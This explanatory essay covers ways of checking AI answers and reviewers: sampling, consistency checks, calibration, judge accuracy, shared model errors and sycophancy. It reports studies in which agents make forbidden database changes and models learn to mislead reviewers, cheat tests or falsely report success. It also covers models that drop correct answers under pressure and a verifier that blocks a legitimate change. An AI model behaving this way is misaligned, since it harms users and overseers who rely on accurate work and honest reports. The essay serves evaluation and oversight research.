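To test an answer to a factual question, a user can ask the question again in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes. If a model is guessing someone's birthday, for example, its guesses will probably vary.

The wording of answers varies even when the model isn't guessing, so comparing texts word for word would raise many false alarms. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues deal with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method has three steps:

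1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks each word.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
3. Calculate how spread out the answers are across the groups.

The measure of spread is called entropy. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

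where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, for a total of about 0.90. The unit is called a nat. If all ten answers had meant the same thing, the entropy would have been zero, and if all ten had been different, it would have been 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for entropy calculated without grouping by meaning and 50% for chance. Semantic entropy is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check, but it is a poor reason to reject one outright.

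The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a popular misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, in which case the entropy will be zero. The most common answer can also be wrong when the answers vary. DeepSeek-V3 gave either 2 or 3 every time it counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", so choosing the more frequent answer could not have produced the correct count, which is 1.

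Suppose a model makes 900 true claims and 100 false ones, and that 70 of the false claims are guesses and 30 are learned misconceptions. Suppose also that repeated sampling catches 90% of the guesses and none of the misconceptions, and passes 90% of the true claims. Then 810 true claims and 37 false ones pass, so a claim that passes is about 96% likely to be true, up from 90%. Thirty of the 37 false claims are misconceptions, which more sampling won't expose.

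High entropy can be harmless too. Ten requests for "a good novel about the sea" may produce ten different good novels. The grouping can also go wrong. "Queens" implies "New York City", but not the reverse, so a strict two-way test would put these two correct answers about Feynman's birthplace in different groups.

Repeated sampling works best for questions with one short answer. A user who wants to test a long biography can break it into separate claims, turn each one into a question ("Which year did she move to Vienna?") and sample several answers to each question. With only ten samples, there is a 35% chance of missing an alternative answer that the model gives 10% of the time.

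### Answers that have to fit together

Repeating a question tests whether a model gives the same answer each time. A consistency check asks different questions whose answers must be related in a known way. Suppose a forecasting system gives a 70% probability that a bill will pass this year and, in a separate conversation, a 60% probability that it will not. The bill must either pass or not, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%.

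The user now knows that something is wrong without knowing whether the bill will pass. The two probabilities add up to 1.3 instead of 1, so at least one of them must be off by 0.15 or more. A gambler who trusted both would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the bill passes and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket wins, so the gambler loses 30p whatever happens.

Many other relationships work in the same way:

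- A bill can't be more likely to pass by June than by December.
- A patient can't be more likely to have both diabetes and asthma than to have diabetes.
- A journey can't take longer because someone states its length in miles instead of kilometres.

Such checks are most valuable where nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested a chess program that plays better than any human. They gave White's position to Black and Black's to White, which should leave the player to move with the same chance of winning. For some positions, the program's estimate of that chance changed a lot. At least one of the two estimates had to be badly wrong, though no grandmaster could have said with authority what the correct one was.

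A failed check usually doesn't show which answer is wrong. The forecasting system may have been right about the 70% and wrong about the 60%, or the reverse. Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% gives 54% and 46%, but this only removes the contradiction. If the true probability behind the 70% forecast is 95%, rescaling to 54% makes that forecast worse. The failed check is a reason to trust both numbers less, and the user should look for information about the bill itself.

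The questions must also be related in the way the user assumes. "Will the bill pass?" and "Will Parliament reject the bill?" aren't opposites, because Parliament may run out of time. Probabilities that sum to 1.01 are nothing to worry about. Other small differences may come from the randomness in how models choose words, so it is best to ask each question several times and compare the averages.

Passing a consistency check is usually much weaker evidence than failing one. A system passes if it gives a false claim a 90% probability and the claim's denial 10%, or if it gives 50% to everything. Developers could also build a system that calculates the denial's probability by subtracting the claim's from 100%. It would always pass this check, but its forecasts would be no better.

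### Stated confidence

Users can also ask a model how sure it is. If the model says "90%", the number is useful only if about 90% of such answers turn out to be right, which is what calibration means. Nobody can check this from a single answer. An evaluator needs many questions with known answers and proceeds as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to each question and its stated confidence.
2. Put answers with similar confidence into the same group.
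3. For each group, compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers.
4. Average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It is 90% confident in 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 60% confident in the other 100, of which 65 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points. Since the groups are the same size, the average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 7.5 points. The results for each group are more informative than the average because they show that the model is too confident in its 90% answers and slightly too cautious in its 60% answers. A user who sees "90%" on a similar question should therefore read it as about 80%.

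A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help users decide which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time and gives 75% confidence for every answer has zero calibration error. A second model might give 95% confidence for half of its answers and 55% for the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. It would also be perfectly calibrated and right 75% of the time overall, but its users would know which half is more likely to be wrong.

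The Brier score, which meteorologists use to assess weather forecasts, distinguishes between these two models. For each answer, the evaluator takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The model that always says "75%" scores 0.1875, and the other scores 0.1475. An evaluator should ask for the Brier score, or something like it, as well as the calibration error.

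Combining subjects can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers about both law and geography, but is right 80% of the time about law and 100% of the time about geography, it will look perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two. A lawyer needs the figures for law alone. These percentages are uncertain when they are based on few answers.

A user can rely on a model's stated confidence if such numbers have matched its accuracy on thousands of similar questions, even though the model may not have based the number on the process that produced its answer. Without that record, "I'm 99% certain" adds no reason to trust the answer. A low number still deserves more attention than a high one, because a user who was about to rely on an answer has little to lose by checking it if the model rates it at 55%.

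### Which test to run first

A test is worth running if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose that acting on a false claim costs a company £1,000, and 10% of an AI system's claims are false. The check that catches 80% of false claims prevents an average loss of £80 per claim, and the one that catches 20% prevents £20. If each check takes £30 of somebody's time, the company should run the strong one and skip the weak one. (It should also allow for the time it will lose when true claims fail.)

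After a claim passes the strong check, the chance that it is false is about 2.3%. If acting on a false claim would cost £1,000, the expected loss is £23, so a second check that costs £30 isn't worth buying even if it is perfect. If acting on a false claim would cost £100,000, the expected loss is still about £2,300, and the second check is worth £30 if it catches even 2% of the remaining errors. To do that, it has to catch kinds of errors that the first check misses. A company that has already sampled an answer ten times would do better to read the answer's source than to sample ten more times.

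For everyday questions, it is sensible to start with the tests that take seconds. Opening a cited page comes first because it brings in information from outside the model. The model's stated confidence takes no extra time to check, and is worth using if someone has measured its calibration on similar questions. Asking the opposite question or repeating the original one takes a few minutes by hand, but software can do both automatically, so a company could run these tests on every answer and have a person review the suspicious ones. People often ask the same model whether it is sure, or put the question to a second model. Both are quick, but the first model may change a correct answer under pressure, and the second may share the first one's errors.

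Formal proof used to be the last test to try because it took so long, but it is quickly getting faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Fast formalisations can still be bad, and a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was "riddled with errors". But mathematicians can now reasonably ask for Lean code before they spend weeks reading an AI-written proof, and then focus on checking that the code proves the right theorem.

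When a mistake could be disastrous, users should go straight to an independent source rather than start with the easiest test. Sampling, consistency checks and stated confidence all depend on the model's own answers, so a mistake the model has learned thoroughly can pass all three. A pharmacist who receives an AI-generated dose for a newborn should look it up in a current paediatric reference before giving the drug, even if the model gave the same dose ten times with a stated confidence of 99%.

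## How well people and AI checkers find errors

Many AI outputs can't be checked against a source or a formal proof, so a person or another AI system has to judge whether they are right. Either reviewer can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. The rate of one mistake means little without the rate of the other, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything or avoid all false alarms by accepting everything.

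### Missed errors and false alarms

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both rates for 12 people with teaching experience. An AI judge had scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants scored the videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to use in the analysis. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

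The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the AI's score at 2 or lower out of 5. They also gave ratings that low to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

An objection from such an expert is more likely to be right when errors are common. Suppose 100 of an AI judge's 1,000 scores are wrong. The experts would object to 44 of the wrong scores and 90 of the correct ones, so only about one objection in three would be right. Of the 866 scores they accepted, 56 would be wrong, which is 6.5% instead of the original 10%. An objection would be a good reason to recheck a score, but not enough to overturn it.

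AI reviewers can be much more lenient than this. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), AI agents handled requests from simulated airline and shop customers, and could change bookings and orders in a database. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, read transcripts of 2,160 conversations and passed or failed each one. Two people labelled a sample of 120, which Im weighted to represent the whole set.

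The AI judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. The human labels implied that about 43% of the conversations were failures, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the failures and failed about 3% of the successes. Out of 1,000 conversations, it would pass about 550 successes and 399 failures, so a conversation it passed was 58% likely to be a success, compared with 57% for one picked at random. Rerunning the judge would not have exposed the problem, because it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

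In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the company's policy did not allow, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation. The judge passed all 11. The conversation about the cancelled booking had ended politely and smoothly.

### What makes AI reviewers stricter

Im tried giving the judge the full transcripts, the policy document and a stronger model. These are some of the results for the 11 forbidden changes and for the 55 conversations that the human labellers considered correct in every respect:

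| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| A simple rule | 0 | 2 |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also marked 73% of the correct conversations as failures. The simple rule, which doesn't use a model, also caught every forbidden change and marked only two correct conversations as failures. It checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change and left it alone otherwise. Someone has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change. The rule also doesn't check whether the change was right, so it missed 25 conversations in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

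Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates a reviewer's ability from their strictness. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and F the share of right outputs that they reject. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

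A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. A lower c means the reviewer rejects more of both kinds.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used these measures to test whether an impressive account of how an answer was checked makes AI reviewers gullible. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, such as one for an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. Half of the recommendations met every requirement, and the other half failed one. For each flawed recommendation, the models could see a customer review that revealed the problem.

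The researchers presented some recommendations with no account, some with a four-step summary, and others with a longer walkthrough of every requirement. The most elaborate version added a claim that one requirement had been double-checked. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, that was the requirement it broke. All the accounts came from templates, so they did not record what a model had done.

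Across 4,551 judgements, the reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors whichever account they saw. But when the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the share of good recommendations that the reviewers wrongly rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one. Sensitivity hardly changed (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68), while response bias (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the reviewers became stricter but not much better at recognising errors. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B changed most, wrongly rejecting 58% of good recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but these increases could be due to chance.

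In about 60% of these false alarms, the reviewer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated this complaint and reduced false alarms in all five models. Even with the name added, elaborate accounts made the three non-Claude models reject more good recommendations. About half of the remaining false alarms were based on missing confirmation, such as when no customer review confirmed that a restaurant met a requirement. Missing confirmation may be a reason to look for more information, but it isn't evidence that the recommendation is wrong.

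In a batch of 500 good and 500 bad recommendations, the detailed account would prevent about seven missed errors and cause about 105 more false alarms. The extra strictness would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues tested only errors visible on the screen, so a detailed account might still distract reviewers from an error that takes effort to find.

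### Human checkpoints

Having people approve a few important decisions during an AI system's work may prevent more errors than asking them to review the finished product. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 200 social-science projects, using three modern health datasets and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In 100 projects, the agents did everything. In the other 100, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. Three experts, who did not know which system had produced each project, found critical failures in 72% of the fully automated projects and 16% of the others.

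Human judgement accounts for only part of this difference. In a further 80 runs, the researchers switched the human checkpoints and the fixed code on and off separately. The failure rate was 20% with both, 35% with only the code, 45% with only the checkpoints and 70% with neither. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the difference between 20% and 35% is three runs.

The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, because it counted a person's refusal to publish a flawed project as a success but did not measure how often people refused sound work. A person who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. Of the 100 projects with checkpoints, 35 lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 projects counted as failures, so a person presumably stopped at least 19 of the flawed projects. This is good evidence that checkpoints can keep bad studies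 from being published, but a university considering them would also need to know how many good studies they would block.

### When two models agree

Asking a second model is much cheaper than asking a person, and agreement between two models can look like strong confirmation. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, both will be right on 810 and both wrong on 10, and they will disagree on 180. When they agree, they are right 810 times out of 820, or 98.8%.

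Now suppose they are both wrong on 50 questions. Each model still makes 100 mistakes, so both are right on 850 questions and they disagree on 100. They agree on the other 900 and are wrong on 50 of those, so the chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises from 1.2% to 5.6%, although neither model has become less accurate. Comparing their answers also reveals only 50 of the first model's 100 mistakes, instead of 90.

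Two models can easily agree by accident on a yes-or-no question, because if both are wrong, they must give the same answer. If they independently guess an obscure person's birthday, they will rarely pick the same wrong date. Agreement on an open-ended question is therefore stronger evidence that the answer is right, unless both models have learned the same mistake.

Recent measurements show how much error models actually share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models with public weights whether claims from five datasets were true. They calculated how often two models accept the same false claim using the formula

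shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. In the example of two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.44 if both are wrong on 5% of questions.

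Gorbett and colleagues measured a lower average correlation between the models' answers, about 0.25, after correcting for the models' tendency to say "yes" too often. They measured it only on false claims, but if it held for every question in the example, the models would be right about 96.2% of the time when they agreed. Actual pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, the figure was below 3%.

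Choosing a second model from a different developer did little to reduce shared error. In one analysis, using classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.36 for models in the same family to 0.26 for models in different families. But shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation affects only the second term of the formula, so a less accurate second model can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so it is worth testing a particular pair before relying on it.

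Users can find some shared errors without an answer key by showing both models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. In tests, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which a panel of nine frontier models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues' own tests used one-word answers from models that had not written out any reasoning, so the exact rates may not apply to systems that reason or search the web first.

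### Errors that reviewers miss

Training can also make a model's errors harder for people to find. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers give lower ratings to answers with errors they notice, so those errors become rarer. Answers with errors that reviewers miss are rewarded as if they were correct, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers can't see.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training removes exactly those 80, the model is much better, but the same reviewers catch none of the remaining 20, so their detection rate falls from 80% to zero. The model could also learn to present wrong answers more convincingly without making fewer mistakes, which would be worse.

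*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, applies this argument to AI-written safety research. Human scientists also want their reviewers' approval, but the researchers argue that training optimises AI-written research more strongly for approval. They add that AI systems may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it.

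Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the main experimental evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could test. They approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, but the work was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward method and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

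The programming test shows how this selection can work. People in a pilot study usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The trained model wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and its code was less readable. On the story questions, it learned to invent evidence or select only evidence that supported its answer.

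*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) identifies serious problems with the story experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which stood in for human reviewers during training, was not given the stories. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could teach little except how to sound convincing.

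When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They corrected only one of the three experimental settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept the general argument that training on approval can reward misleading people, but they object that the experiment reveals little about how often this happens in ordinary training.

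The corrected experiment suggests that training a model on reviewers' approval is less dangerous when the model can find the right answer and the reviewer can recognise it, because the model can then win approval easily by being right. The danger is greater when either condition fails. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as AI systems take on work that is harder to verify.

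Two other studies are consistent with the argument but don't measure how many errors people miss. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a top rating to more than 80% and also increased unverified claims and vague wording. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues observed that evaluators relied more on fluent writing and other surface features as tasks became denser.

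### AI-written critiques

An AI reviewer can be more useful if it explains what is wrong instead of only giving a verdict, because a person can then check the objection. One video in Dong and colleagues' study explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. It said that cells copy their DNA during a stage called prophase I, but they do so earlier, during interphase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI identified the mistake, and if a critique names the stage, anyone can check the claim in a biology textbook.

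The experts also became more accurate after reading the AI's scores and comments. On scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale. But no control group scored the videos again without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues instead used the experts' own first-round scores as the reference, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

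A critique can also understate a problem that it correctly identifies. One project in Zhu and colleagues' experiment tried to measure the effect of a Chinese rural health insurance scheme on inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. A statistical test showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, which made the comparison invalid. The AI reviewers at first treated this as a problem the agents could fix, and treated it as fatal only after further rounds of criticism. A person then refused to publish the study. Someone who had read only the first critique might have approved it.

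Sending critiques straight back to an AI agent has worked less well. Without any checks, 11.1% of the conversations in Im's experiment included a forbidden change. Im added an AI verifier that examined each change before the agent made it, and in some versions the agent could revise its plan in response to objections. No version significantly reduced the number of forbidden changes. In one case, the verifier rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it found no confirmation of the order's status in the conversation. The status appeared 950 characters into a message, but the software had passed on only the first 800. A person who read the verifier's objection could have found the status by opening the full message.

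Critiques are harder to use when the objection is a matter of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues discuss methods that break a difficult question into parts that people can judge separately. This helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but someone still has to combine the answers. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe, but all rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave. A critic who examined the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with the data or calculations, and a reader who counted them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident in the system's safety.

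## How AI systems respond to a challenge

Someone who thinks an AI system's answer is wrong can also tell the system so. It may withdraw the answer, defend it, or apologise and repeat it. None of these reactions shows whether the answer was right. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT maintained that court cases it had invented were real, while other models have abandoned correct answers because a user typed "Are you sure?"

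When an AI system abandons an answer after a challenge, this is evidence that the answer was wrong only if the system abandons a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. If it abandons 60% of both, the user learns nothing from the change about whether the original answer was right. Likewise, when the system keeps its answer, this is evidence that the answer is right only if it keeps a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

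### When a revision is warranted

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, consider a model's revision warranted if the information available when the model makes it, including whatever the user has just supplied, favours the new answer over the old one. It doesn't matter whether the new answer turns out to be correct.

For example, a model answers a yes-or-no question of a kind it gets right 90% of the time. The user then cites a source that gives the opposite answer and is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that the model's answer is right falls from 90% to about 79%, so the model should keep its answer but express less confidence in it. If the source is instead right 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 32%, and the model should switch. Switching would be the right response even if the source turned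 out to be wrong this time.

Sycophancy means giving a user's unsupported opinion more weight than it deserves. A model that accepts a correct guess only because the user insisted on it has been sycophantic, even though its answer improved. Most experiments on sycophancy record only whether answers got better or worse, so they measure only indirectly whether the model had good reason to change its answer.

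### From "Are you sure?" to current models

In an early experiment called FlipFlop, Laban and colleagues asked models "Are you sure?" after they answered. The models reversed about 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026). Newer models seem to change their answers less often. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked the same question, and 15–34% when a user raised a false objection.

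An objection that gives no reason can do more harm than good. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which answered 119 correctly. When every answer was met with only "I think that's wrong", the model abandoned 71 of its correct answers and corrected only 12 of its wrong ones. Even if it also changed all its other wrong answers, at most 53% of the answers it abandoned were wrong, compared with about 40% of all its original answers.

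More capable models have a milder form of the same problem. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), five Gemini models judged whether computer code met a list of requirements, then received a complaint that named no fault. Their stated confidence fell by about as much for requirements the code met as for those it didn't. They wrongly reversed their verdict on 12.2% of the requirements the code met.

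Users can also mistake a polite reply for a change of position. Alnasser and colleagues sent scripted objections to 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. The models apologised to the user, praised them or otherwise took their side in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. Among replies with an explicit apology, 59% kept the claim, compared with 68% of the others. These labels came from an AI judge, which matched a human's labels for what happened to the claim only 71% of the time, mostly because it is hard to tell when a claim has only been softened. Still, the gap between tone and content is large enough that a user who reads "I apologize" should compare the new claim with the old one.

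How often models kept their advice also depended on the kind of objection. They kept it 6.7 percentage points less often than average when told they weren't qualified to give it, and 9.4 points more often than average when the objection was to the grounds for the advice, such as "That's baseless". Neither objection contained any information about whether the advice was good.

### Who makes the claim

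Many researchers think AI systems are sycophantic because training rewards them for winning approval. Shapira and colleagues think this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, on multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. To each question they added a statement endorsing the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible. They kept the option the same but varied whether the statement came from the user, a neutral third party, or an apparently credible source, such as an expert, a reference work or several independent sources in agreement.

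The models sometimes followed each of these sources. They followed the neutral third party least often, the user more often, and credible sources far more often still. They were more likely to follow a source when the researchers told them it had been right more often in the past. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

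The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they said that only factual correctness would count. The user's mistaken opinion had about the same effect either way. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is partly a by-product of a useful general tendency to revise answers in light of new information. The models give too much weight to a user's unsupported assertion. Training for approval may still have created this fault, because a habit learned from pleasing users could persist when no user will see the answer.

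The models were responding to descriptions of sources that they could not check. Most models shifted their answers nearly as much when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the result came from the tool itself. Someone who writes "my textbook says" may therefore get a model to concede even if the textbook says something else.

### Whether firmness costs openness

Resisting users is only desirable if a model still accepts good evidence. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and paired them with suggestions of the correct answer, so that half of all suggestions were right. The two Claude models adopted these shares of the suggestions:

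| Model | From the user | From a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of suggestions from credible sources. Attributing a suggestion to a credible source raised Sonnet 5's adoption rate by 20 points and Opus 5's by only six. Opus 5 was firmer, but there is no evidence in these figures that it was better at telling a credible source from a bare opinion.

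Opus 5 may have been right to keep some of its answers. A model that is rightly 99% sure of a yes-or-no answer should still be about 96% sure after a source that is right 80% of the time contradicts it. The averages combine good and bad suggestions and don't account for how sure the model was, so they can't show how often Opus 5 should have changed its mind.

Shapira and colleagues give two more reasons to think that resisting users and ignoring good evidence go together. When they instructed models not to defer to the user, the models also became less willing to follow credible sources. Across the frontier models, the drop in deference to users and the drop in willingness to follow credible sources had a correlation of 0.87. They then searched two small open models for weights that supported sycophantic answers. Setting 1,000 of these weights to zero, out of billions, made the models less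 sycophantic and barely affected their performance on other tasks. But the models also corrected fewer of their mistakes when a reliable source gave them the right answer.

The connection is only partial, though. When the researchers searched for weights that made models follow credible sources, without using any examples of sycophancy, about a third of the 1,000 weights they found had also appeared in the original search. By comparison, repeating the original search with different examples found 70–85% of the same weights. The two behaviours may therefore depend largely on different weights.

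Results from other models also suggest that a model can be firm without leaving so many of its wrong answers uncorrected. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions about computer-generated images and then challenged their answers. Unsupported assertions raised the rate at which models abandoned right answers by 6 to 73 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the firmest but corrected the fewest of its wrong answers. Grok 4.6 was similarly firm and corrected substantially more. The experiment scored changes by whether the new answer was correct, so some of Grok's corrections may have been lucky responses to claims that deserved little weight.

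Bui found a way to make models firmer while keeping them almost as responsive to valid criticism. Before a model reads any criticism, it writes down its main claims, how it checked each one and how confident it is. In 75 trials with sound reports or calculations, models spoiled 55% of the drafts after mistaken criticism without this record, and 12% with it. After valid criticism, they fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts with the record, compared with 24 without it. The timing mattered, because models that wrote the same record after reading the criticism still spoiled 45% of the sound drafts. Ordering a model to stand firm worked less well, since it also made the model reject more valid hints.

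### Separating evidence from pressure

Real conversations often mix evidence with pressure. A hospital manager might tell a model, "The lab found bacteria, and I need you to recommend antibiotics." If the model then recommends them, it may have responded to the lab result, the demand or both. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates the two influences by presenting the same case in four versions: with relevant evidence, with pressure, with both and with neither.

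Each version needs a fair comparison. The one without evidence contains a remark that leans the same way but has no bearing on the question. The one without pressure still mentions the manager, who now makes no demand. Here are some invented results for the claim "The patient should receive antibiotics", showing the probability that a model gives it:

| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant evidence | 40% | 50% |
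| Relevant evidence | 70% | 75% |

The effect of each factor is its average effect with and without the other:

evidence = ½ [(70 − 40) + (75 − 50)] = 27.5 points

pressure = ½ [(50 − 40) + (75 − 70)] = 7.5 points

This model responds mainly to evidence. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would see a 35-point rise but couldn't tell how much of it came from the manager's demand.

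Guo and Cui ran the test on small open models with 36 scenarios, asking for a probability, a judgement (support, oppose or uncertain) and a recommended action. They scored movement in judgements and actions from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no net movement. Evidence moved Qwen3-8B's judgements by 0.35, and pressure moved them by 0.12. Pressure moved its recommended actions by 0.18, while evidence had no clear effect on them. The same model could therefore judge a claim mainly by the evidence but recommend an action because someone demanded it. A user who gets a model to change its recommendation should ask whether its view of the facts has changed too.

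Models can also overcorrect when told to resist pressure. When Guo and Cui gave Gemma3-12B this instruction, its probabilities moved less in the direction of the demand but more overall, because some now shifted the opposite way. This is not an improvement, since a demand without evidence is no reason to move in either direction. It would still have looked like a success in a study that measured only how often models gave in.

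### Follow-up or side by side

The same objection can have different effects depending on how the user presents it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and collected cases where another model disagreed. The first model was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest. They then presented the objection in several ways, either as a user's follow-up or alongside the original answer for the model to judge.

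The table gives average results. The last column is calculated from them on the assumption that exactly half of the original answers were wrong.

| How the objection arrived | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Chance the original was wrong if the model switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
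| Formal follow-up with only the other answer | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |

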